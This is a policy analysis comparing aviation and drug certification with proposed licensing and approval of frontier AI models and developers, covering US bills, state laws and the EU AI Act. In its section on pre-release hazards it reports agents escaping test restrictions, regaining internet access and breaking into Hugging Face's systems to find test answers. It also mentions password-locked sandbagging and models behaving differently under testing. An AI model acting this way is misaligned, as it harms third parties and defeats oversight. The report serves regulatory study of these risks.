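| Airworthiness certificate | One aircraft's match to the design, and its condition | A check that a running service uses the approved model and settings | Partial |
| Air operator certificate | The airline's ability to fly safely | A license for whoever runs the model or puts it to work | Partial, because several companies share the job |

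### Exact copies

A trained model is mostly a file of numbers, called its weights. A computer can copy the file exactly, and a quick calculation on each copy shows whether even one number has changed. The main risk that a production certificate addresses is that a unit will differ from the approved design, as when an aircraft is missing a bolt or a medicine is contaminated with bacteria. For copies of a model, that risk almost disappears.

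Exact copying also has drawbacks. A contaminated batch of ointment harms only the patients who use it, but a flaw in a model's weights is in every copy from the first day, as the software fault was in every 737 MAX. Anyone who steals the weights also has the working product. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for an American AI regulator modeled on the FAA, notes that the thief is then in the same position as a company that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

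The remaining conformity problem is whether a company is running the model that the regulator approved. *Certified Safe* calls replacing it with another model "model substitution". Outsiders would struggle to notice this, because they see only the model's answers, which vary at random even when the model stays the same. *Certified Safe* compares the problem to Volkswagen's emissions fraud, in which 11 million cars carried devices that cut emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. An AI developer could do something similar, since researchers have trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the user types a password.

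An inspector with access to the company's servers could compare the files. Without that access, the regulator may have to depend on employees to speak up, as happened at Volkswagen, where an employee defied his supervisors and told regulators about the devices.

### What can change after approval

A company can also change what an approved model does while leaving most or all of the model as it was:

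- **Fine-tuning** is further training on a smaller set of examples. It can make a model better at medical questions, or undo its training to refuse dangerous requests.
- **The system prompt** is a set of instructions that the company places ahead of each user's message.
- **Safeguard settings** control the filters and monitors that block or flag dangerous requests.
- **Tools** such as a web browser, a code runner or a payment account let the model act as well as answer.
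- **Hosting** means the computers and software that run the model. It determines who can reach the weights and what anyone records about their use.

Suppose a regulator approves a model as a customer service chatbot. If the company then gives it a code runner and the passwords to its servers, the weights stay the same but the worst possible accident becomes much worse. A model can also become more capable when its owner changes nothing. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which users ask a model to reason step by step, immediately improved models that were already in service, according to *Certified Safe*.

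The proposal therefore ties each approval to a stated use. If a developer alters the weights during the approval tests, it must repeat a large, representative sample of those tests. After approval, the developer must tell the regulator before fine-tuning the model to fix a safety problem, and it may have to repeat some tests while the model stays in service. The regulator and the developer would also retest the model periodically with the latest methods for drawing out its abilities.

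This resembles the FAA's distinction between major and minor design changes, but it would be harder to apply. An engineer can usually work out which parts of an airplane a longer fuselage affects, whereas nobody can yet reliably predict which of a model's behaviors fine-tuning will leave unchanged. The proposal also covers only the model, not the products that other companies build on it, where many changes to prompts and tools happen.

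### Carpenter and Ezell's objections

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether the conditions that make drug approval work exist in frontier AI. It defines approval regulation as a system in which a firm must run tests and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. The FDA can do this because it knows which molecule it is judging, which company is responsible and which harms to look for, and can see that the trials are taking place.

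They object that modifications make it hard to say when a model becomes a new product that needs its own approval. Modifications also make it harder to combine evidence. The FDA can combine the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same drug. If a thousand companies each run their own modified version of a model, an accident at one of them is weaker evidence about the rest.

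*Certified Safe* answers part of this question with a threshold: any model that a company plans to train with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations needs approval. The threshold determines which new models the regulator examines, and the company must declare its plans before training. But the report cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. A fixed threshold would therefore eventually miss dangerous models, while a falling one would bring in far more developers than the regulator could handle. The report calls this a "deep" challenge, its term for a problem that needs much more work before approval can succeed.

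Carpenter and Ezell also object that nobody understands AI's harms well enough. Drug reviewers know that many drugs damage the liver, how to measure the damage and roughly how often to expect it. AI experts may be able to name a harm but not its probability, and there may be harms nobody has thought of, so tests would cover only the harms people had imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for instance, regulators ran stress tests that did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

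They answer that regulators can learn. The American drug law of 1906 only let the government act against drugs already on sale. As pharmacology and statistics improved, the law began to require review before sale in the 1930s and proof that a drug works in 1962. Registration and incident reports could build up similar knowledge about AI. *Certified Safe* would likewise start with broad principles and write more specific rules later, adding special conditions for unusual models, as the FAA did when it set 32 for the Airbus A380. Even so, the report considers it a deep problem both to write the list of requirements and to show that a model meets them.

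Learning works best for harms that are common enough to produce reports and mild enough to recover from. Carpenter and Ezell admit that there may be no good way to recover from the most severe risks, which are the main reason people propose approval for frontier models. Learning also depends on companies doing the follow-up work. Drug companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs the FDA approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26.

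Their last main objection is that the risks can spread. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, but a model that helps someone attack a power grid harms people who have never used AI. The attacker could also use a model from a country with weaker rules, so approval in one country gives its people limited protection. Carpenter and Ezell think countries would need common minimum rules and ways to monitor development together. They find some encouragement in drug regulation, where Europe began with looser standards than the United States and moved toward the American ones.

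Regulators may at least be able to find the developers. Training a frontier model takes huge amounts of computing power and money, which data center owners and investors can see. *Certified Safe* rates secret training as a "shallow" problem partly for this reason, but it also relied on reporting rules in a 2023 executive order that President Trump has since revoked. Secret use of a model is harder to detect.

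Product approval might also influence a developer's general conduct without a separate license for the developer. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies earn most from their newest products, so they want to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge the next one. *Certified Safe* expects the same in AI, where new models overtake old ones within a year or so. But Ranbaxy falsified its data even though it also depended on future approvals.

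### How a rare failure passes the tests

The formula for contaminated vials also applies to tests of a model. Suppose that a model fails dangerously once in every million uses, and that a regulator runs 10,000 independent trials that resemble real use. The chance of seeing at least one failure is

$$1-(1-0.000001)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.01$$

The regulator would see nothing wrong 99 times out of 100. If people then used the model 100 million times, it would fail about 100 times.

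The regulator would not know that the rate was one in a million. After 10,000 trials without a failure, it could say with 95% confidence only that the model fails less than about 3 times in 10,000. A model just inside that limit would fail about 30,000 times in 100 million uses.

Testing a model does not use it up, which gives AI testers one advantage over drug laboratories. A developer could run the 3 million trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure. It would still need a reliable way to recognize that failure among the results, which is difficult if the failure is a subtle error in computer code.

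The trials would also have to resemble real use. The formula is too optimistic about this because models, unlike vials, face some users who look for ways to make them misbehave. Once one of them finds a prompt that works, others can copy it, and a failure that was one in a million in testing becomes common. Carpenter and Ezell add that training may teach advanced models to behave well in tests and differently afterwards.

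Testers are more likely to find failures if they search for them instead of sampling at random. AI companies call this search red teaming. An engineer testing a sterilizer does much the same by putting the spores where steam arrives last. But the engineer knows where that is, and nobody has comparable knowledge of a model's weak points.

### Hazards before release

Even a perfect test at release would come too late for some hazards. Thieves can steal a model's weights as soon as it is trained. The developer can use the model internally without ever selling it. The model can also cause an accident during training or testing. With drugs, by contrast, Carpenter and Ezell see little risk that anyone will seize a failed drug from the shelf and use it for something else.

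In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The models were working as agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions on computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives this sequence:

1. In May and June, OpenAI trained several research models that it did not intend to release. Some agents got around restrictions that were supposed to keep them off the internet and separate from each other. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May.
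2. On July 4, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI's security staff opened an incident the next day, fixed some weaknesses and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests.
3. By July 8, agents had regained access to the internet.
4. On July 11, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and over the following days they extended their access.
5. On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
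6. On July 19, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems led to an investigation, which connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day.
7. On July 21, OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible.

Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

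The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills, and Fortune (2026) reports that they were looking for the answers in Hugging Face's datasets. The test had 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident. OpenAI concluded that the agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible, and tried riskier methods instead.

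Axios reports that OpenAI first described the most capable model involved as "pre-release". In August the company called the main model internal-only and said it had never been meant for the public. If that is right, no regulator would ever have received an application to release the model.

Product approval could add to this hazard. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards during the tests to find out what its models could do and choose suitable safeguards for release. A regulator that demands proof of what a model can do would be asking for more tests like these, so it also needs to know whether the developer can run them safely.

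How a developer handles warnings is a question about the organization. At OpenAI, one team noticed the agents' behavior in May, a different team handled the July outage, and the leaders who handled the outage did not understand what the agents had been doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. An aircraft factory's quality system must include a procedure for finding and removing the causes of faults, and a licensed AI developer could be required to do the same when an agent escapes its test environment. The license could also require that a named manager be told of every escape, and set a deadline for telling the regulator.

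This might not have been enough. Boeing had a procedure for correcting faults, yet the FAA let it treat related violations as isolated. The public also knows most of these details from OpenAI, although METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organizations, published an independent investigation of the agents' behavior on the same day.

Drug regulation already reaches back before sale, because a company needs the FDA's permission to test a new drug on people. *Certified Safe* proposes a similar permission before a company trains a large model. The company would have to:

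- describe the model and how it will train it
- predict the model's abilities at several points during training
- show that it has suitable safety measures
- use data centers that the regulator has certified for security

The regulator would inspect the work during training and could stop it if the model became much more capable than predicted. The permission would depend on the model's size, so it would cover a large research model that the company never planned to sell. An inspector at OpenAI in late May might have heard about the agents' behavior. An application filed before training probably would not have revealed it, because the agents used weaknesses that OpenAI did not know about.

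Certified data centers would reduce the risk of model theft but not remove it. *Certified Safe* cites RAND research which found that even large investments in security might not stop a hostile government from stealing a model.

### Europe's license for designers

*Certified Safe* applies aviation's production certificate to data centers, but an AI developer's work is mostly design. EASA's approval of aircraft design organizations in Europe fits that work more closely than the FAA's production certificate does, in three ways.

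Approval of a design requires an independent check of the evidence that it is safe. An AI developer similarly needs someone other than the team that trained a model to check the model's safety results.

In aviation, an approved company can also clear its own minor design changes. AI developers change prompts and safeguards far more often than aircraft makers redesign wings, and a regulator that had to approve every change would fall behind. But the effects of fine-tuning are hard to predict, which suggests that AI developers should start with narrower privileges than aircraft makers have.

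If most of an AI developer's safety team resigned, a regulator able to restrict the developer's approval, as EASA can in aviation, could act before the next release.

But aircraft designers have far better standards to work with than AI developers do. EASA can ask whether a company has shown that its wing meets a detailed rule, and few such rules exist yet for AI models. Without them, an assessor might approve a company for careful procedures that test the wrong things. The FDA had a similar problem in its software pilot, where it appraised firms but could not say which scores predicted safe products.

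The European approval is the better starting point, but it also leaves out hazards that are important in AI. A thief who steals an airplane's drawings still has to build the airplane, and drawings cannot break into another company's computers. A license for AI developers would need to add security, containment during tests and control of internal use. Some parts of the factory certificate would also be useful, including the duties to control suppliers, correct faults and tell the regulator about major changes in the organization.

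### Who resembles the airline?

When a developer runs its own chatbot, it is both the producer and the operator, like an aircraft manufacturer that also runs the airline. It chooses the safeguards, watches how people use the model and can withdraw it within minutes.

A cloud provider that runs the model for other companies has some of an airline's duties. It protects the servers that hold the weights, and it may know who its customers are. It does not usually decide what the model is for, and in that respect it is more like a company that stores and maintains other people's airplanes.

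A business customer makes the decisions that most resemble choosing a route. Suppose a bank uses a model to answer customers and move their money. The bank writes the system prompt, connects the model to its payment system and decides which transfers an employee must check. But it may not know how the model behaves in unusual cases. Carpenter and Ezell warn that companies that deploy a model may have neither the expertise to test it properly nor access to the developer's private information about it.

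An airline solves a similar problem partly by following the manufacturer's instructions. *Certified Safe* proposes that each approved model come with a "deployment card" listing the lawful conditions of use, and with instructions for keeping the model safe. The card resembles an airline's operations specifications and could require monitoring or an emergency shutdown procedure.

Each company could be responsible for the parts of the system it controls. The company that hosts the model would answer for security, the safeguards it runs and its ability to shut the model down. A bank that uses the model would answer for the tools it connects and the employees who check the results. Licensing every business customer the way airlines are licensed would be impractical, because there are so many and most use AI only for low-risk tasks such as drafting emails.

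### Open weights

Some developers publish a model's weights, and then no single company has the airline's role. Anyone can download the model, fine-tune it, remove its safeguards and run it on private computers. Anyone who modifies an approved airliner needs the FAA to approve the change, but a regulator might not know that a modified model exists.

The developer also loses the power to withdraw the model. The FAA could ground the Boeing 737-9 after the door plug blowout because it knew which airlines had the airplanes. Nobody has a list of everyone who has downloaded a model, and deleting the original file does not delete the copies.

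A regulator would therefore have to do almost all of its assessment before release, and consider what others could turn the model into, without relying on the developer's safeguards. *Certified Safe* accepts part of this when it recommends that testers fine-tune an open model as part of their tests. Those tests would still cover only the methods known at the time, and if someone found a better one a year later, the regulator could not recall the model.

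## Do current AI laws and proposals cover the model, the developer or both?

Most current AI laws and proposals cover both the model and the developer, mainly by requiring the developer to publish documents about its safety work and about each model. No American law requires a frontier developer to have a license or a regulator's approval before it releases a model. Several proposals would let the government stop a dangerous model, usually after the developer has started using or selling it. An EU procedure assesses a company's quality system together with its product, but it applies to few AI systems.

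### Choosing whom to cover

California's SB 53 (2025) covers a company that has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, but most of its duties concern how the company manages risk in general, not that particular model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should identify large developers by their spending. Their sample text covers any company that spends more than $1 billion in a calendar year on developing advanced AI. They also want the rules to focus on the company's procedures more than on individual models. They do not propose a license, and they leave open how strict the rules should be.

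Their first reason is that training computation has become a poor guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The small model beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but it almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed that month. Such models also do better with more time to think, which a threshold based on training does not measure.

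Training computation is also hard to define. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to count the computation that produces artificial training data, whether to count a failed run that engineers restart from an earlier point, and when training ends if a model keeps learning after release. Companies would have an incentive to choose the answers that kept them under the threshold. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would be worse in one respect, because it would reward companies for not looking for those abilities.

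Some risks also are not tied to any one model, such as a spy stealing a valuable algorithm or an employee sabotaging the company's monitoring. If a company trains ten models with 0.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> calculations each and runs them together as a team of agents, no model crosses the threshold, although the company has used nine times the threshold in total.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. American law regulates banks largely as organizations, because a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. A drug already in the pharmacy normally cannot become riskier because of something its maker does, although the next batch can be worse, which is why the FDA inspects plants. A model that runs on the developer's own servers resembles the bank's product, because the developer can weaken its safeguards while people are using it.

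A spending threshold would also miss a small company that downloaded a published model and fine-tuned it for hacking at a tiny fraction of $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan see exempting small companies as an advantage, because regulators have few experts and should concentrate them on the largest developers. This is reasonable while dangerous abilities are expensive to produce, but less so as costs fall.

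### Testing or stopping the model

In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. Your AI Reference (2026), citing the news site FedScoop, reports that the order set up voluntary federal reviews of frontier models. Amodei welcomed the order as an incremental step toward a greater role for government. These reviews can find problems, but developers can avoid them.

Two bills would go further. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House in July. It would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers a system only if training it cost more than $100 million in computing and, where the operator offers it to others, it earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies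 would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would bar the release of "superintelligence" and pause advanced AI development until Congress creates a federal agency to protect the public. According to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. Applying this definition would require testing for these abilities. Senator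 Mark Warner has separately proposed that the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology lead a process for testing and verifying models.

### What the states require

Since January 2026, California's law has required developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially changed frontier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. The state receives reports of serious incidents and regular summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. It can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but no official has to accept the framework or the report before the model goes on sale. If an aircraft factory were regulated this way, it would publish its own quality manual, and the FAA would act only if the factory broke its own rules.

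New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents (72 hours) and places an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois legislators passed a third law, SB 315, in 2026. Amodei, whose company supported all three, describes them as transparency legislation. He thinks this approach was right while the risks were uncertain but is no longer enough.

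### The FRONTIER Act licenses the assessor

The main federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23. Its duties increase with the size of the company:

| Company | Threshold | Main duties at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
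| Large frontier developer | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Hire a licensed assessor |

The yearly auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework can still pass. The licensed assessor, which the bill calls an independent verification organization, judges whether the framework is good enough. It also examines the company's governance, its monitoring and its response to the risks it found. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, a standard similar to the one the FDA applies to drugs. A company with $1 billion in revenue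 and $3 billion in AI spending over three years would need the auditor but not the assessor.

The bill licenses only the assessor. To get a license, an organization must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit the methods and benchmarks it will use. It then reports at least every six months to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot edit the findings first. Its reports cover internal use as well as released models.

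The department must revoke an assessor's license if models that it verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the assessor had reported the problem and the developer failed to fix it. This gives assessors a reason to be strict, but developers choose which assessor to hire, so one known for strictness may lose customers. The bill leaves most of the rules on conflicts of interest to the department. The duty to hire an assessor begins only a year after the department licenses one with the capacity to take the work, so very large developers would face no assessment if nobody qualified.

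Registration resembles a license in that a large developer may not develop, release or operate a frontier model without a current filing, but the department does not judge whether the company is competent. The filing contains names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the company pays a fee. The bill gives the department no ground for refusing a truthful filing.

The power to stop a model belongs to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". In outline, this is a present or impending risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The process has several steps:

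1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, after giving the company a chance to fix the problem unless there is no time.
2. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, at which the government must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most.
4. The Secretary can replace it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and which the Secretary can renew only on a new finding.

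An order would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, unless the order made an exception. This partly addresses the problem Carpenter and Ezell raised about modified models, at least for the company that receives the order. A company that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day, and people who willfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

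A federal official can issue the order only if a model is dangerous, so a finding that the company was badly run would not be enough. Under the bill, the order is the only way federal officials can restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A court could still require the company to meet its reporting and assessment duties.

As introduced, the bill would also stop states from filling this gap. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports, or require them to obtain any certification, registration or other approval to develop or release a model. States could still regulate businesses that use AI. The result would resemble American medicine, in which the federal government oversees manufacturers and the states license doctors and pharmacists, except that the federal government would not approve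 the product.

### Anthropic's framework

Amodei's company, Anthropic, published its own plan in June (Anthropic, 2026). It would cover developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Anthropic would be among the companies covered, so it is partly proposing how it should be regulated.

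The developer would test its models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. It would publish a company-wide safety framework and, every six months, a risk report. It would also publish a system card when it released a significantly more capable model or weakened the safeguards. A named corporate officer would be responsible for the framework, much like the accountable manager at an aircraft manufacturer.

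An independent evaluator would get the unredacted reports and access to the company's most capable models, and would publish a review. Anthropic recognizes that developers might choose the most lenient evaluator, so it suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. This is a better safeguard than letting each developer choose.

The developer would also need a security program covering its model weights, training computers and staff. It would have to test its defenses regularly by attacking them, and report the kinds of weakness it found.

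On blocking models, Anthropic offers a range of options. In the main one, an agency could act on any of four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was not sufficiently independent or qualified.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The risk assessment or the evaluation found that a released model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.

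The first three violations concern how well the developer and evaluator did their work, so the agency could act before anyone had shown that a model was dangerous. It could fine the developer, stop it from releasing further covered models until it corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Stopping further releases resembles the FDA's practice of holding up new drugs at a plant that failed a routine inspection, and it would put pressure on the whole company without requiring a company license.

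Anthropic also lists ways to prevent abuse of this power, such as making the agency go to court or forbidding it to rely on its own assessment of risk. Under the second limit, if a qualified evaluator with enough access wrongly passed a model, the agency would have to accept the result even if its own experts could see the mistake.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley plan

The oldest American plan described here is also the closest to a developer license. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page framework for an independent body that would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. A license would require a company to maintain programs for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants.

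This makes testing part of the organization license. The licensing body would check that the company had a good testing program, but the framework does not provide for it to approve each model. As in the FDA's software pilot, much would depend on whether assessing the company's procedures could predict which products were safe. The one-page framework could not settle that question, and Congress never enacted it.

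### What the EU assesses

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats high-risk systems and general-purpose models differently.

High-risk systems under the EU AI Act include some used for hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification. Companies must carry out a conformity assessment before they sell one. For most of the uses listed in the Act, the company does this itself, by checking its quality system and technical documentation against the law. AI in products that already need approval, such as many medical devices, goes through the procedure for that product.

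High-risk biometric systems can follow another route, in which an outside body first assesses the company's quality system and then each AI system listed under it. The quality system covers matters such as design, testing, data management and incident reporting. For each AI system, the body examines the technical documentation and can demand more evidence or run its own tests. After approval, it audits the quality system periodically. The company must tell the body about planned changes to the quality system, and needs the body's approval for any change to the product that could affect compliance. The company may assess itself instead only if it has fully applied the official European standards.

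This outside route is close to paired licensing, since the company needs both findings to sell the product. But it does not license the developer, because the approval of the quality system covers only the listed systems, and a company that lost it could still develop and sell other AI.

General-purpose models, including frontier models, have no such assessment. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations may pose systemic risks. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

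A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. A company that signs the code's safety chapter writes a framework for how it will assess and limit risks across its models, and a separate report for each model explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It sends both to the Commission's AI Office. The company decides whether to release a model, without waiting for the office's approval.

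The Commission can act after a model is released. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine the developer. It can also ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine a developer that refuses.

### The measures compared

| Measure | Object examined | Who examines | Power to block | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 executive order | Frontier models | Federal government, if the developer agrees | None through a voluntary review | Signed |
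| California SB 53 | Company framework and a report on each new model | The developer | None before release; the state can seek fines | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | The developer, with a state oversight office | None before release; the state can seek fines | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Company framework, governance and handling of risks | Licensed private assessor for the largest developers | Commerce Secretary can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | In House committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
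| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to shut a system down, and incidents | Department of Homeland Security | Department can order a shutdown after an incident | In House committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | AI systems with certain abilities | A new federal agency | Bars release and pauses advanced development | Introduced in both chambers |
| Anthropic's framework | Models, company framework and security | Independent evaluator, then an agency | Several options, including a ban on further releases | Proposal |
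| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Company's risk and testing programs | Independent licensing body | Refusal of a license | Never enacted |
| EU AI Act, outside route for biometric systems | Quality system and technical documentation | Assessment body | No certificate, no sale | Adopted; duties phase in |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Company framework and a report on each model, under the code | AI Office | Commission can seek restriction or withdrawal after release | In force |

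### Would these rules have caught the Hugging Face breach?

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face is a useful case to apply the rules to because it began inside OpenAI, during a test of unreleased models.

The AI Kill Switch Act would not have covered the incident, although its sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing.

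California's law and Anthropic's framework, which both predate the breach, would probably not have required an incident report either. Both treat a loss of control as reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the breach is not known to have hurt anyone. Both also require scheduled reports on risks from internal use, which might have revealed some of the problem, but only when the next one was due.

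The duties in EU law apply mainly to models that a company places on the European market, so they would largely not cover a research model that never left the laboratory.

The FRONTIER Act comes closest, because it would make any loss of control of a frontier model reportable within 72 hours, even if no one is injured. If the evasions that one OpenAI team noticed in late May counted as a loss of control, OpenAI would have owed the government a report about six weeks before the break-in. But the bill does not define "loss of control", and a company could argue that an agent that gets onto the internet during a test is still under its control. The duty would also apply only if the model exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> calculations.

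### Which FAA certificates do the proposals copy?

The testing and the blocking power in Amodei's essay come close to a type certificate, but the detailed framework from his company, Anthropic, is weaker. An aircraft designer has to prove its case to the FAA before the aircraft enters service. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer in good standing could release a model without waiting for the agency, and the agency would have to establish a violation to stop it. This is more like letting an airliner into service and grounding it if an outside review goes badly.

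The framework also copies parts of a production certificate, including the accountable officer, the written procedures and the duty to report faults. Its security program has no close counterpart in a production certificate. The agency would not have to approve any of this before the developer started work.

The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent of the type certificate. Its emergency order resembles the FAA's order that grounded the Boeing 737-9, and its assessors do some of what FAA auditors do at a factory. But the FAA can amend or suspend a manufacturer's production certificate, and the Commerce Department would have no certificate to act on. The Act's licensed assessors work for a company separate from the developer, unlike the Boeing employees who make findings for the FAA. This makes them more independent but probably less familiar with the developer's systems.

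The Blumenthal–Hawley plan most resembles Europe's approval of aircraft design organizations. Regulators would assess whether a company could develop and test models properly, but they would not separately approve each model, as Europe does with each aircraft design. The EU's third-party assessment of biometric systems covers both the company's processes and the product, but those products are far simpler than a frontier model.

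None of these American plans has a real equivalent of the airworthiness certificate, which for AI would confirm that the model a company is running is the one evaluators tested. The FRONTIER Act's assessors would have access to the developer's systems and could check this, but the bill does not require them to. The plans also largely lack an equivalent of the air operator certificate. A bank would need no federal permission to connect a tested model to its payment system, and any rules on how it did so would come mostly from banking law and the states.

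### Congress since the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). When the new Congress meets in January, unpassed bills will expire and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. President Trump can still veto any that pass.

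By early December neither chamber of Congress had voted on a bill to approve frontier models or license their developers. On December 1 the House voted 249 to 176 to pass a permitting bill that makes data centers pay for the new electricity supply they need, as CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* reports. The bill regulates the buildings and their power supply, not the models.

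Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the session ends and is also drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure. A new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety plans to help write such laws.

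The main dispute is over federal limits on state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the FRONTIER Act grew from a draft published in June, which would have restricted state laws for three years. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, told a panel on December 1 that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The bill introduced in July has no time limit, so it would restrict state laws for longer than the draft he was criticizing. At the same event, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued that companies need one consistent national standard and that conflicting state rules are hardest on small businesses.

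Trahan's outline of November 19 would make the federal rules a minimum and let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She has not released the full text, but if the final wording follows the outline, a state could require frontier developers to hold a license even though Congress did not.

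## How could model approval and a developer license work together?

Two American proposals combine a license for the company with approval of its models. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would require AI companies to hold a federal charter and to get federal approval before releasing high-risk systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a company would need authorization to develop or distribute an advanced model, and each model would need approval before deployment, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Each proposal would create a new federal agency to run its system.

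The hypothetical scheme below combines parts of the aviation and medicines systems to show how model approval and a developer license could work together from day to day. No government has adopted or proposed it in this form, and its numbers are illustrative assumptions, except for a few deadlines from published proposals.

### What the license and the approval would examine

A developer would need the license before it trained a frontier model, because some hazards begin during training. It would also need an approval for each model before offering that model to customers. The license would cover five parts of the company's work:

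| Part of the work | What examiners would check | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Who can copy the weights, and whether hired attackers can steal them | The security program in Anthropic's framework |
| Internal deployment | Which models staff and agents use inside the company, and what those models can reach | The FDA's permission to test a new drug on people |
| Test integrity | Whether tests stay contained, and whether people outside the training team check the results | EASA's independent check of design evidence |
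| Incident reporting | Whether warnings reach a named manager and the regulator on time | The FAA's 24-hour defect reports |
| Change control | Whether the developer classifies changes correctly, logs them and can undo them | The privileges of an approved European aircraft designer |

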